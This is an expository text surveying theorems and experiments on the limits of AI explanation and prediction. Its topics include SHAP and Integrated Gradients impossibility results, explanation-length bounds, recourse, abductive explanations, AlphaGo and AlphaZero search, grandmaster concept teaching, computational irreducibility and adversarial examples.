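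Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can happen with any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a chosen set of reference cases, the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

A method is linear if, whenever a model is only a sum of one function per feature, each feature receives the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

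Now imagine a user who wants to know whether raising one feature a little would raise or lower the output, and who has only the attribution to go on. The user can adopt any rule for turning attributions into answers. The rule's specificity is the chance of answering "raises" when that is true, and its sensitivity is the chance of answering "lowers" when that is true, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, whatever the rule,

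$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on each, so no rule can guarantee a better score than that. The same limit applies to other questions about the response, such as whether the output changes at all.

The proof works like the table. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, there is a model that has both, because one can keep the nearby behaviour fixed and adjust the model further away until the average gives that attribution. If the score at 60 thousand is 0.8, setting the score at 20 thousand to 0.1 produces an attribution of +0.1. If the score at 60 thousand is 0.1, setting the score at 20 thousand to 0.8 produces the same attribution. Linearity extends the proof to models with many features, since the constructed model can ignore all but one of them.

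The theorem assumes that the baseline includes cases outside the range of changes that interests the user; a single training example outside that range is enough. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain, for any behaviour near the applicant, models that behave that way there and continue in straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not, which is why a reader could recover the linear lender's scores exactly from SHAP. The proof covers continuous features, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that it extends to features with more than a few distinct values.

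People read attributions as predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who analysed cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. Shapley values do not guarantee that inference, although it may have been correct in that study.

A few unusual models are enough to break a guarantee, so the theorem alone does not show how often attributions mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also considered the average case, using simple models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a bell curve. At the input x = 1, and with any baseline over which xⁿ averages between 0.5 and 1, the sign of any complete and linear attribution differed from the sign of the slope in more than a quarter of the models.

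They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tables (credit approvals, for instance) and three image collections. For 20 test cases per network, they moved single features up and down by as much as a tenth of their range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the attribution would have predicted the change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and the plain gradient (the model's slope at the input) did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but no method did so on images.

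The success on tabular data shows that post hoc explanations can sometimes help prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on such data are often simple, so that the gradient at one point is a fair guide to how the model behaves nearby. They also prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient always separates features that matter from features that don't. But they warn that, without strong additional knowledge of the model, a user can't know in advance whether a method will work for a given task.

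### Any short explanation leaves something out

An attribution is only a handful of numbers, so a richer explanation might allow better predictions. Some results about the length of an explanation apply whether it consists of numbers, rules or prose. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A text that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity because one line of code can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

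Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function g that stands in for the model f. If g is less complex than f by more than a fixed constant, the two must differ on at least one input. Otherwise, the program for g would also compute f, and f would be no more complex than g.

The theorem compares the explanation's length with that of the model's shortest possible description, which may be much smaller than the model's file. A network with billions of numbers could in principle compute a rule that fits on a page, and that page would be a perfect explanation. It is hard to tell whether a given network has such a short description, because no general procedure can compute the shortest description's length, called the Kolmogorov complexity. The theorem also guarantees only that a shorter explanation makes at least one error. An explanation that is wrong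 about one applicant in a billion is consistent with the theorem and would still be excellent for prediction.

Rao also estimates the length of approximate explanations. If a model's output cannot change faster than a certain rate, one can approximate the model by dividing the inputs into small boxes and listing one output for each box. Halving the permitted error means cutting every feature twice as finely, which multiplies the number of boxes by four if there are two features and by about a billion if there are thirty. This growth applies to one general method, and a particular model may allow a far shorter description. An explanation that only has to be accurate in one region can also be much simpler than one that covers all inputs.

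Rao concludes that no regulation can achieve unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once, though some proposals implicitly demand all three. The European right to explanation, as the Court of Justice reads it, does not obviously do so. It covers a decision about one person and requires a concise account, which need not reproduce the whole model.

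Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in the task as well as the model. They prove that four things cannot hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation short enough to understand, and complete faithfulness. By complete faithfulness they mean that a fixed program could calculate, from the explanation alone, how probable the AI is to give any output, to any desired accuracy. Their inequality is

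$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log Q(Y\mid X)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[L|e_X|+2\log(L|e_X|+1)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[C(Y\mid X)\big]+c$$

Here X is an input, Y is the right output, and Q(Y | X) is the probability that the AI produces it, so the first term is small when the AI performs well. The length of the explanation in characters is |e_X|, and L is the largest number of bits needed to encode any character. C(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that turns X into Y, and c is a constant that does not depend on the AI. In words, the AI's average error plus the length of a completely faithful explanation cannot be much less than the complexity of the right outputs.

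The reason is that an explanation of this kind can serve as part of a program. Someone who has it can calculate the AI's probabilities and give shorter codes to more probable outputs. The explanation and the code for the right output together produce Y from X, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that does so. If that program is a million bits long and the AI is good enough that the code takes only 1,000, the explanation must supply about 999,000 bits, or more than 140,000 characters at seven bits each.

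A model's own file is a completely faithful explanation, but it is too long for anyone to read. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small language model with seven billion parameters takes up 56 billion bits even when compressed. A person reading day and night at normal speed would get through about four billion bits a year, so reading the file would take 14 years.

Suzuki and Wang's inequality can force explanations to be long only when the correct outputs are intricate but not random, as when a question has one correct answer that depends on many stored facts. If the correct output is a series of coin tosses, the first term is large even for the best possible AI, and that term alone can account for all the complexity on the right-hand side. Suzuki and Wang cannot measure this kind of non-random complexity for any real task, but they hypothesize that language has it, noting that computers wrote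 poor text until large models arrived.

They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application, and say that regulators should assume explanations will always be unfaithful to some degree. "Incomplete" would be a better word than "unfaithful". For example, the statement that a lender refuses everyone with high debt omits most of the lender's rule, but it can be true without exception, and anyone can use it to predict those refusals.

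### Advice that has to jump

People who want to change a model's decision don't need a complete description of the model if they know which way to change their inputs. Advice on what to change should point towards a change that they can manage and that achieves their goal, whenever one exists. It should also be robust, so that a tiny difference between two people never changes the advice abruptly. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for any reasonable measure of success, there are continuous models for which no attribution method has both properties.

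Their example comes from van Erven's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. In it, a hypothetical website accepts a portrait only if the person stands out from the background. The website squares the difference in brightness between the two, x, so it accepts a background that is either much lighter or much darker than the person. If the two are almost equally bright, the user can fix the picture by lightening or darkening the background.

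Suppose the user needs to raise x² by 2 and can change x by at most 2. At x = 0.6, only lightening the background works, because darkening it raises x² by at most 1.6, and at x = −0.6 only darkening works. Between −0.5 and 0.5, both work. As Fokkema and colleagues show, useful advice must therefore be positive above this range and negative below it. If the advice changes without a jump, it must be zero somewhere inside the range, where the user gets no advice although either change would succeed.

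In experiments, LIME, SHAP and two gradient methods all produced flat maps for one rejected photograph, with no part of the picture standing out. The user could not tell from these maps what to change, even though a darker background would have been enough to get the photograph accepted.

Counterfactual explanations always provide a workable change if one exists, so they cannot be robust. Two nearly identical photographs may get opposite advice, and both pieces of advice may be correct. This does not harm users who follow their own explanations, but it can mislead anyone who tries to predict the model's behaviour from someone else's. For example, "lighten the background" is bad advice for a picture whose background is already rather dark.

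Unlike Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, this one covers every attribution method, including counterfactuals, but it applies only to inputs near the places where the best direction switches. Fokkema and colleagues expect most non-trivial models to have such places, because even a quadratic function does. A method can avoid the conflict by listing all the workable changes instead of choosing one. The conflict also disappears if the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that every mixture of two accepted inputs is accepted too. There is then exactly one closest accepted input, and it shifts gradually as the starting point shifts. Linear models have this property, but few others do.

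### When an explanation rules something out

The results so far suggest that explanations work better on simple models. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves theorems to this effect for tabular data, by considering which decision rules an explanation lets a reader exclude. With two yes-or-no features, there are four kinds of applicant and sixteen possible rules for approving or refusing them. Learning that one applicant was approved leaves eight. Adding the counterfactual "with high debt, the lender would have refused" leaves four. The explanation is informative because it excludes rules that the approval alone did not.

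With continuous features there are infinitely many possible models, so the definition has to refer to the outputs that the model might give to a random sample of other inputs. An explanation is informative if there is some chance that it rules out at least one pattern of these outputs that was still possible after the reader learned the original decision. Whether an explanation is informative depends on which models the reader considered possible to begin with.

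The table summarises the main results. An anchor is a rule describing a range of inputs around the case in question, most of which get the same decision. It is perfect if all of them do.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function, even one with limited slope | the slope is limited and can only change gradually |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
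| Imperfect anchor | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Perfect anchor | | the model is a decision tree of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Closest counterfactual | | the model is a tree of any depth or a continuous function |

A tree of unlimited depth can isolate any finite number of inputs in tiny regions and decide each one independently, while the rest of the tree compensates to keep the SHAP values the same. A tree of limited depth has a limited number of branches, so it can do this for only a limited number of inputs. For the same rich classes, any finite number of gradients, SHAP explanations or ordinary counterfactuals still rules out nothing. SHAP can fail even on simple models if two features always move together, because it depends on how the model treats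 combinations of those features that never occur.

The closest counterfactual succeeds because it gives information about more than one input. Since no smaller change would have altered the decision, every input nearer to the original than the counterfactual must get the original decision. The applicant with both faults used this to work out the lender's whole rule. But Günther and colleagues point out that practical software searches for a close counterfactual without proving that it is the closest. An applicant who receives one can be sure only of how the model treats that one other input.

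Background knowledge can make a weak explanation useful. Suppose the earlier applicant, with an income of 40 thousand, a score of 0.6 and an attribution of +0.1, also knows that the score never falls as income rises. Her score and attribution imply an average score of 0.5, so the scores at 20 and 60 thousand must add up to 0.9. Since the score at 60 thousand is at least 0.6, the score at 20 thousand is at most 0.3. She therefore knows that a fall in income to 20 thousand would lower her score by at least 0.3. Neither the attribution nor the knowledge about income would have been enough on its own to rule out that her score would stay the same.

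Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that whoever supplies an explanation should also supply facts about the model's simplicity or stability. Their standard is low, because an explanation counts as informative if it settles the decision in even one tiny region, so the negative results are strong and the positive ones modest. But the standard is strict in counting only what a reader can rule out with certainty. An explanation that makes one model much more probable than another may be useful to a reader who is content to be right most of the time. Günther and colleagues leave such cases to future research, and say that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs.

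### Explanations with a guarantee

Perfect anchors are informative even for very complicated trees, and research in formal explainability aims to produce explanations of that kind. Marques-Silva and Huang describe the field's central concept, the abductive explanation, in *Explainability is Not a Game*. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose present values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any feature would break the guarantee.

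Each abductive explanation is an if-then rule that a reader can apply to new cases. For the lender that requires a high income and low debt, the explanation of an approval includes both features, so it covers only identical applicants. The explanation of a refusal can be more useful, since "if debt is high, the lender refuses" covers half of all combinations. For the more generous lender that requires only one of the two, "if income is high, the lender approves" is a complete explanation of the same approval. The two lenders' abductive explanations therefore differ, although their SHAP explanations were identical.

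Marques-Silva and Huang use a similar comparison to criticise SHAP. In their example, a college has a model that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. It predicts one for every honours student. For other students, it predicts seven if they study arts and come from an urban household, four if they study arts and come from elsewhere, and zero otherwise. For an honours student who studies science and comes from an urban household, honours status alone guarantees the prediction, and the abductive explanation names nothing else. If all combinations are equally common, SHAP gives honours status a value of exactly 0, household about 0.08 and field of study −0.5.

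Honours status gets a value of zero because it raises the prediction compared with some students and lowers it compared with others, and the differences cancel. That value is correct as a share of the gap between this output and the average. But a reader who used these numbers to predict the output would expect a change of field to matter, when it makes no difference for this student.

To find an abductive explanation, a program can start with the full list of features and try removing them one by one. After each removal, it runs a solver, a tool for automated reasoning, to search for an input that keeps the remaining values but gets a different output. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the feature stays off the list; otherwise the program puts it back. This takes one solver run per feature, and for a large neural network even one run can take too long to be practical.

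Researchers are reducing this computation by reasoning about something simpler than the network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) replaces the network with a much smaller one, built so that any set of features sufficient for the small network is provably sufficient for the original. *FAME* (2026) uses guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs instead of exact values. It produced explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, where exact methods become impractical. The resulting lists of features can be longer than necessary, but the method includes a way to measure the largest possible excess.

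A guaranteed explanation may cover hardly any other cases because it has to name nearly every feature. In work on neural networks, the guarantee also holds only for changes within a defined range. If that range includes only slight alterations to one photograph, a reader learns nothing from the guarantee about how the network will label a different photograph.

### Running the model instead

When the question is precise enough, there is a more direct way to answer it. To find out how a model responds to a change, make the change and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs this takes. Suppose a user wants to know whether changes of up to δ in one feature can move the output by at least ε, and the output cannot change faster than a known rate L. If the user tries n random changes, the chance of detecting such an effect is

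$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

and there are no false alarms. With a rate of 1, changes of up to 5 percent and an effect of 1 percent, five runs detect the effect more than 90 percent of the time. The cost rises steeply when several features change together. For ten pixels, where a watermark might be, the same reliability takes about 20,000 runs. A computer can manage that easily for many models, but the number keeps growing exponentially with the number of features.

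The theorems about attributions do not apply to this method, because it does not first reduce the model's behaviour to a few numbers. It needs access to the model, but a regulator could require a lender to run its model on an applicant's altered file and report the result.

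## Why decisions reached by search are hard to foresee

Running a lender's model on an altered file is quick because the model is a fixed function that maps input directly to output. Many programs instead decide by search, generating many possible continuations, scoring them and keeping the best. Baier and Kaisers, in *Explainable Search*, list hospital planning, vehicle routing and energy trading among the uses of such programs. Researchers know them best from board games, and a very small game can show why their decisions are hard to foresee.

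### A tree with four endings

A program has to choose between moves A and B, and its opponent then has two possible replies. The program scores the positions that can result, with higher scores better for itself. After A, they are worth 3 or 5. After B, they are worth 4 or 2.9. The opponent will pick whichever reply is worse for the program, so A is really worth 3 and B is really worth 2.9:

$$\max\{\min(3,\,5),\ \min(4,\,2.9)\}=\max\{3,\ 2.9\}=3$$

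The program therefore plays A. If the 2.9 were 3.1, B would be worth 3.1 and the program would play B. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

The choice depends on the score of a position that never appears on the board, because the program avoids it by playing A. Other scores hardly matter, and the 5 could rise to 50 without changing the choice. Someone who judged each move by the average score of its two endings would prefer A both before the change (4 against 3.45) and after it (4 against 3.55), and so would fail to predict the switch.

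A tree this small still has a short and complete explanation. The program plays A because the opponent could answer B with a reply that leaves the program only 2.9. Real games have much larger trees. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives the number of legal moves per turn as about 35 in chess and 250 in Go. Looking six turns ahead in chess, three for each side, gives 35⁶ or about 1.8 billion lines of play. A person who read one line per second without stopping would need 58 years. In Go, six turns give about 244 trillion lines. Any one of these lines could end in the score that decides the move, as 2.9 did in the small tree, and a person looking at the board cannot see which.

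Chess programs save work by alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program has established that A is worth 3, and the first reply to B that it examines leads to 2.9. It can drop B without examining the other reply, because the opponent can already hold B to 2.9. The decision is the same as before, but the program has no score for the fourth position, which the other reply leads to. Even with such savings, programs examine a very large number of positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a test in which the chess program Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second, or 4.2 billion in the minute it had for each move.

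### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero sample the tree

AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil in October 2015. It examines only a sample of the possible sequences of moves, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Two kinds of neural network guide the sampling. A policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, and a value network estimates who will win from that position.

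The search consists of many simulated continuations, all starting from the current position. At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move a with the highest total of

$$Q(s,a)+u(s,a),\qquad u(s,a)\propto\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where s is the position, Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through this move, P is the policy network's probability for it and N is the number of earlier visits. The bonus u draws the search towards moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches the edge of the explored tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position there with the value network and by playing the game out quickly to the end. It then updates the averages of all the moves along the path. Once time is up, it plays the move with the most visits.

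A simplified example shows how the search can come to favor a move that the policy network rated lower. Results run from −1 (loss) to +1 (win), and a move without visits has an average of 0. The policy network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3, and the bonus added to each move's average is P/(1+N). Every simulation through A returns 0.1, and every simulation through B returns 0.3. The search tries A three times, and A's total falls to 0.1 + 0.7/4 = 0.275. B's total is still 0.3, so the fourth simulation and all later ones go to B. After 100 simulations, A has 3 visits and B has 97, and the program plays B.

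Now suppose the first position the search reaches after B happens to look bad and gets a value of −0.2. B's total drops to −0.2 + 0.3/2 = −0.05, the search goes back to A, and the program plays A. In practice, programs increase the bonus as the total number of simulations grows, so no move drops out for good, but an early evaluation can still determine where the search spends its limited time.

This exploration is non-linear in that it follows no single line of argument. One simulation may follow a sacrifice and the next a quiet retreat, and each result changes the averages that guide later simulations. The lender's function was non-linear in a different sense, since the effect of one feature depended on another.

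AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, uses one network for both jobs and learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. It examined only 80,000 chess positions per second, but made up for this by using its network to concentrate on the most promising lines. In 100 games against Stockfish, it won 28 and drew the rest.

### A short reason and many discarded lines

Silver and colleagues published the statistics behind one move that AlphaGo made in an informal game against Fan Hui. They include the networks' estimates for the candidate moves, the share of simulations each received, and the sequence of moves and replies that the search visited most. A Go player can read that sequence as a reason for the move. Fan Hui played a different reply from the one in the sequence, but said afterwards that he preferred the predicted reply.

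Such a sequence helps to show that a move is good. Showing that it is the best move also requires ruling out every alternative, and the search may have rejected each one because of a different reply several turns deep. The main exception is a move that forces a win, because the alternatives then don't matter. In most positions, the reason for the chosen move can be stated in a sentence, but the case against the alternatives involves thousands or millions of discarded lines.

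Those lines matter for prediction because a small change can make one of them relevant again. In the small tree, "A guarantees at least 3" correctly explains the decision, but it doesn't show that a rise of 0.2 elsewhere would change the move.

People can sometimes reject many alternatives for a single reason. In the forum post *Reasoning is not search*, a chess player describes an online win in which they had to move a rook. Most rook moves would have allowed White a queen check followed by a blocking bishop move, which left three candidates. One commenter objected that a program with good pruning may not need much search either, and the player replied that programs still search orders of magnitude more than people do. The example shows that there can be a short explanation of why the alternatives fail, but a search program doesn't produce one as a by-product.

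Baier and Kaisers want researchers to develop programs that can explain their searches. They point out that a search tree with thousands of positions is hard to understand, even for the algorithm's designer. A chess student would learn too little from seeing the most important squares marked, as a feature attribution might do, and a general account of how the program plays would be too abstract. They think the student should be able to ask whether a knight move, for example, would work as well as the recommended bishop move, and the program should answer using the sequences of moves it explored.

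Sometimes the search will not have explored the alternative that a user asks about. In an example from Baier and Kaisers, a student asks a chess tutor program why it recommends such a timid move when the student could capture the queen. The capture leads to such a bad exchange that the search, guided by the program's chess knowledge, never explored it, so the search tree does not contain the reason. Baier and Kaisers suggest that the program should then run a new search that favours capturing the queen and compare the results, which may even show that the student was right.

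Baier and Kaisers also note that a search program constantly revises its plans, since it searches again before each move. A student who has understood a plan to attack a rook may find two moves later that the program has turned to the centre of the board. They propose that a search could count the user's understanding as one of its goals, which could make its decisions easier to predict. A rescue robot, for example, might choose actions its busy supervisor would expect, even if others were more efficient. They offer these ideas as a research agenda and have not tested them in experiments.

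### Teaching grandmasters to find AlphaZero's moves

AlphaZero's chess is partly familiar to people. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found strong correspondences between many human chess concepts and the network's internal representations, although it was trained without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people do not yet have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

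Their method compares the line that the search chose in a given position with discarded lines that it had rated lower. They looked for a short list of weights that, applied to the network's internal values, gave a higher total at every step of the chosen line than at the same step of the others. Each list was a candidate concept. They eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates because they could not teach them to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the rest because these were no more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

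The grandmasters first solved a set of chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the correct answer. They then saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, but no names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
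| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, they found AlphaZero's move in 25 percent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 percent after it. Results improved for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

This comes close to a forward simulation test because the right answer was whatever AlphaZero would play, although the players were looking for the best move rather than trying to imitate a program. The result is encouraging evidence that examples of a program's calculations can help experts foresee its decisions, but Schut and colleagues call it only a proof of concept. The puzzles before and after may have differed in difficulty, and the lesson may just have prompted the players to look for strange moves. No comparison group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines.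 Even after the lesson, four of the best players in the world missed more than half of the moves, though the researchers had picked unusual positions.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square after Black chased it away with a pawn. Every strong player knows the idea of provoking a weakness, but it works here because of a line in which White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. That line leaves White better once Black's pawn has moved, but would lose if the pawn were still on its old square.

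### Foreseeing the result without the moves

People can still predict some things about a player who is far better than they are. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) considers a game between Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, and an ordinary grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so he would guess the same next move for either. But he can predict that Kasparov will win, because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do and believes he is good enough to do it. Similarly, when a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city she doesn't know, the visitor can't predict any of the turns but can be confident that they will arrive.

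One reader commented that this is no more mysterious than a thermostat. Someone who sets it to 20 degrees can predict the room's temperature for weeks without knowing when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and the number of guests. Another reader pointed out that a pinball also takes an unpredictable route to the hole at the bottom.

If you knew the probability of every bounce, you could calculate where the pinball would end up, but knowing the probability of each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to predict how his game would end. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Suppose you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and an imaginary player called RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecasts of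 the next move are the same for both, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, there is probably a good reason for it that you missed.

To make a forecast of this kind, an observer must know the system's goal and have good evidence of its ability, such as a record of past games. Such forecasts are also more reliable when they claim less. In AlphaZero's 100-game match against Stockfish, a prediction that AlphaZero would not lose would have been right in every game, but a prediction that it would win would have been right in only 28. An observer who can predict the result may still know little about how the system will reach it. The visitor knows that she will reach the airport, but not whether her friend will speed past a school on the way.

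### A proof that smarter systems are unpredictable

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system that is smarter than any human, even if they know its goals. His proof is that if a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system. This contradicts the premise that the system is, by definition, smarter than any person.

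The argument is sound for one kind of prediction. If you could name each of Deep Blue's moves in advance, unaided and during the game, you could play as well as Deep Blue. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the same point but states two conditions that Yampolskiy's proof leaves out: the person must work without a machine's help, and the task must be too complicated for perfect play. Many people already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program can play it better than they do.

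The contradiction arises only if the person predicts every decision that matters. Someone who foresees nine in ten of Deep Blue's moves may still lose the game on the tenth, and so need not be as good as Deep Blue. Like Rao's theorem about short explanations, the proof therefore shows that there must be some errors but not how many. Some moves are easy to foresee, such as the only legal way out of check, and Yampolskiy accepts that people may do better than chance. In Go, AlphaGo's policy network correctly predicted 57 percent of human experts' moves in games it had not seen, while a random guess among 250 moves would be right 0.4 percent of the time.

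A person can still predict the program's next move by running a copy of it on a second computer. This is consistent with the proof, because the person and the computer together play as well as the program. A commenter on Arbital asks whether somebody could do the calculations on paper instead. In principle they could, but AlphaZero examined 4.8 million positions for each one-minute move. Even at one position per second, which is faster than anyone could work, a single move would take almost eight weeks.

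A copy of the program can predict its move only from a known position, so predicting its choice twenty moves ahead requires guessing the opponent's replies. AlphaGo also ran many simulations in parallel, and these could finish in a different order each time, so two copies could choose different moves in a close case.

The proof also implies, though Yampolskiy does not draw this conclusion, that an explanation that let an unaided person predict all of a superior player's moves would have to make that person an equally good player. Schut and colleagues' lesson worked this way on a small scale, since the grandmasters could only get better at finding AlphaZero's moves by getting better at playing those positions.

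### Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility

Yampolskiy also cites two general results about computer programs. One is Rice's theorem, from 1953, which is that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. For example, a chess program could be written to run some other program to its end and then advance its king's pawn. A procedure that could always determine whether the pawn will move could also determine whether the other program ever ends. Alan Turing had already proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

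Rice's theorem rules out a universal method, but it doesn't imply that any particular program is unpredictable. A tournament program that has to move within a minute always stops, so anyone with a copy can find out its move in a given position by running it for a minute. The theorem doesn't even rule out checking the program's behaviour in every legal chess position, since there are finitely many, though there are far too many to check in practice.

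Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to its later states, so that finding its state after a million steps requires working through a million steps. If a search were irreducible, the only way to find out its exact result would be to run it, and predicting that result on an equally fast computer would take at least as long as the search itself.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether such processes can still be predicted in less detail. They studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, and some produce patterns that look random.

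Israeli and Goldenfeld blurred these patterns by replacing each block of neighbouring cells with a single cell, and looked for a rule that the blurred pattern would follow on its own. Their condition was

$$C\big(f_A^{\,T t}\,a(0)\big)=f_B^{\,t}\,C\big(a(0)\big)$$

where a(0) is the starting row, f_A is the original rule, C is the blurring and f_B is the new rule. T is the number of original steps that correspond to one new step. In words, running the original and then blurring the result must give the same row as blurring the start and then running the new rule.

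They found a new rule of this kind for 240 of the 256 automata, though not always a simple one. Rule 146, for example, produces a seemingly random pattern. If each block of three cells is replaced by a single cell, which is 1 only when all three were 1, the blurred pattern follows rule 128, which keeps a cell at 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. Any solid stretch of 1s loses one cell at each end per step, so a stretch of nine is gone after five steps. A person can predict that without a computer, but the fine detail remains as hard to predict as before.

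This finding is weaker than it appears. Rule 146 may not be irreducible, and rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew had been proven irreducible. The blurred version of rule 110 lets us predict only that the sequence 01010, which can occur in the starting row, never occurs again. They also constructed an irreducible automaton with a less trivial predictable part, but they did it by running rule 110 and the simple rule 128 side by side. Some irreducible systems are therefore predictable at a coarser level, but the coarse prediction may not answer the question people have.

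None of this establishes whether a chess or Go search is irreducible, but AlphaZero contains an approximate shortcut to its own searches. Training adjusts its network so that the probability it gives each move matches the share of visits the search gives that move. The network produces these probabilities without any search. AlphaGo's results show how much such a shortcut misses. One of its policy networks, playing without search, won 85 percent of its games against the Go program Pachi. The full program, with search, won 494 of 495 games against Pachi and other programs.

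## How small changes in inputs and training data alter decisions

In the small game tree, raising one score from 2.9 to 3.1 changed the program's move. Models that decide without any search can also switch their answer after a tiny change, or even after none. A bank's model might give a different answer on a loan application when one figure is corrected or one sentence is reworded. The answer might also change after the bank retrains the model on slightly different records, or with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. It might even change when the bank runs the same model on the same application again.

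Someone who has the finished model can test a reworded application before relying on it, but they can't run the same test on next year's model until that model exists.

### Decision boundaries

A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions with different labels. The decision boundary is the line or surface where two regions meet. Suppose a lender's model gives every applicant a score and approves those with at least 0.5. For an applicant who scores 0.51, a slightly lower income could reverse the decision. A small change is usually much less likely to reverse the decision for an applicant who scores 0.9, though this also depends on how steeply the score changes with the inputs.

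In models with many features, the decision boundary can be surprisingly close to an input. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make image classifiers mislabel photographs by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda in this way, and the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99 percent confidence.

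Goodfellow and colleagues explained this as many small effects adding up. If a model's score is a weighted sum of its features, and an attacker moves every feature by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

where w_i is the weight of feature i. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, changing each value by 0.01 in the right direction raises the score by 1.5. If the changes go up or down at random, they mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about 0.004. An attacker who knows the weights can therefore cross a boundary that accidental noise of the same size would almost never reach.

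### Wording and format

Users of a language model can reword a prompt without changing its meaning, so they may not notice that they have changed the input. In an early measurement, Sclar and colleagues found that subtle formatting differences changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

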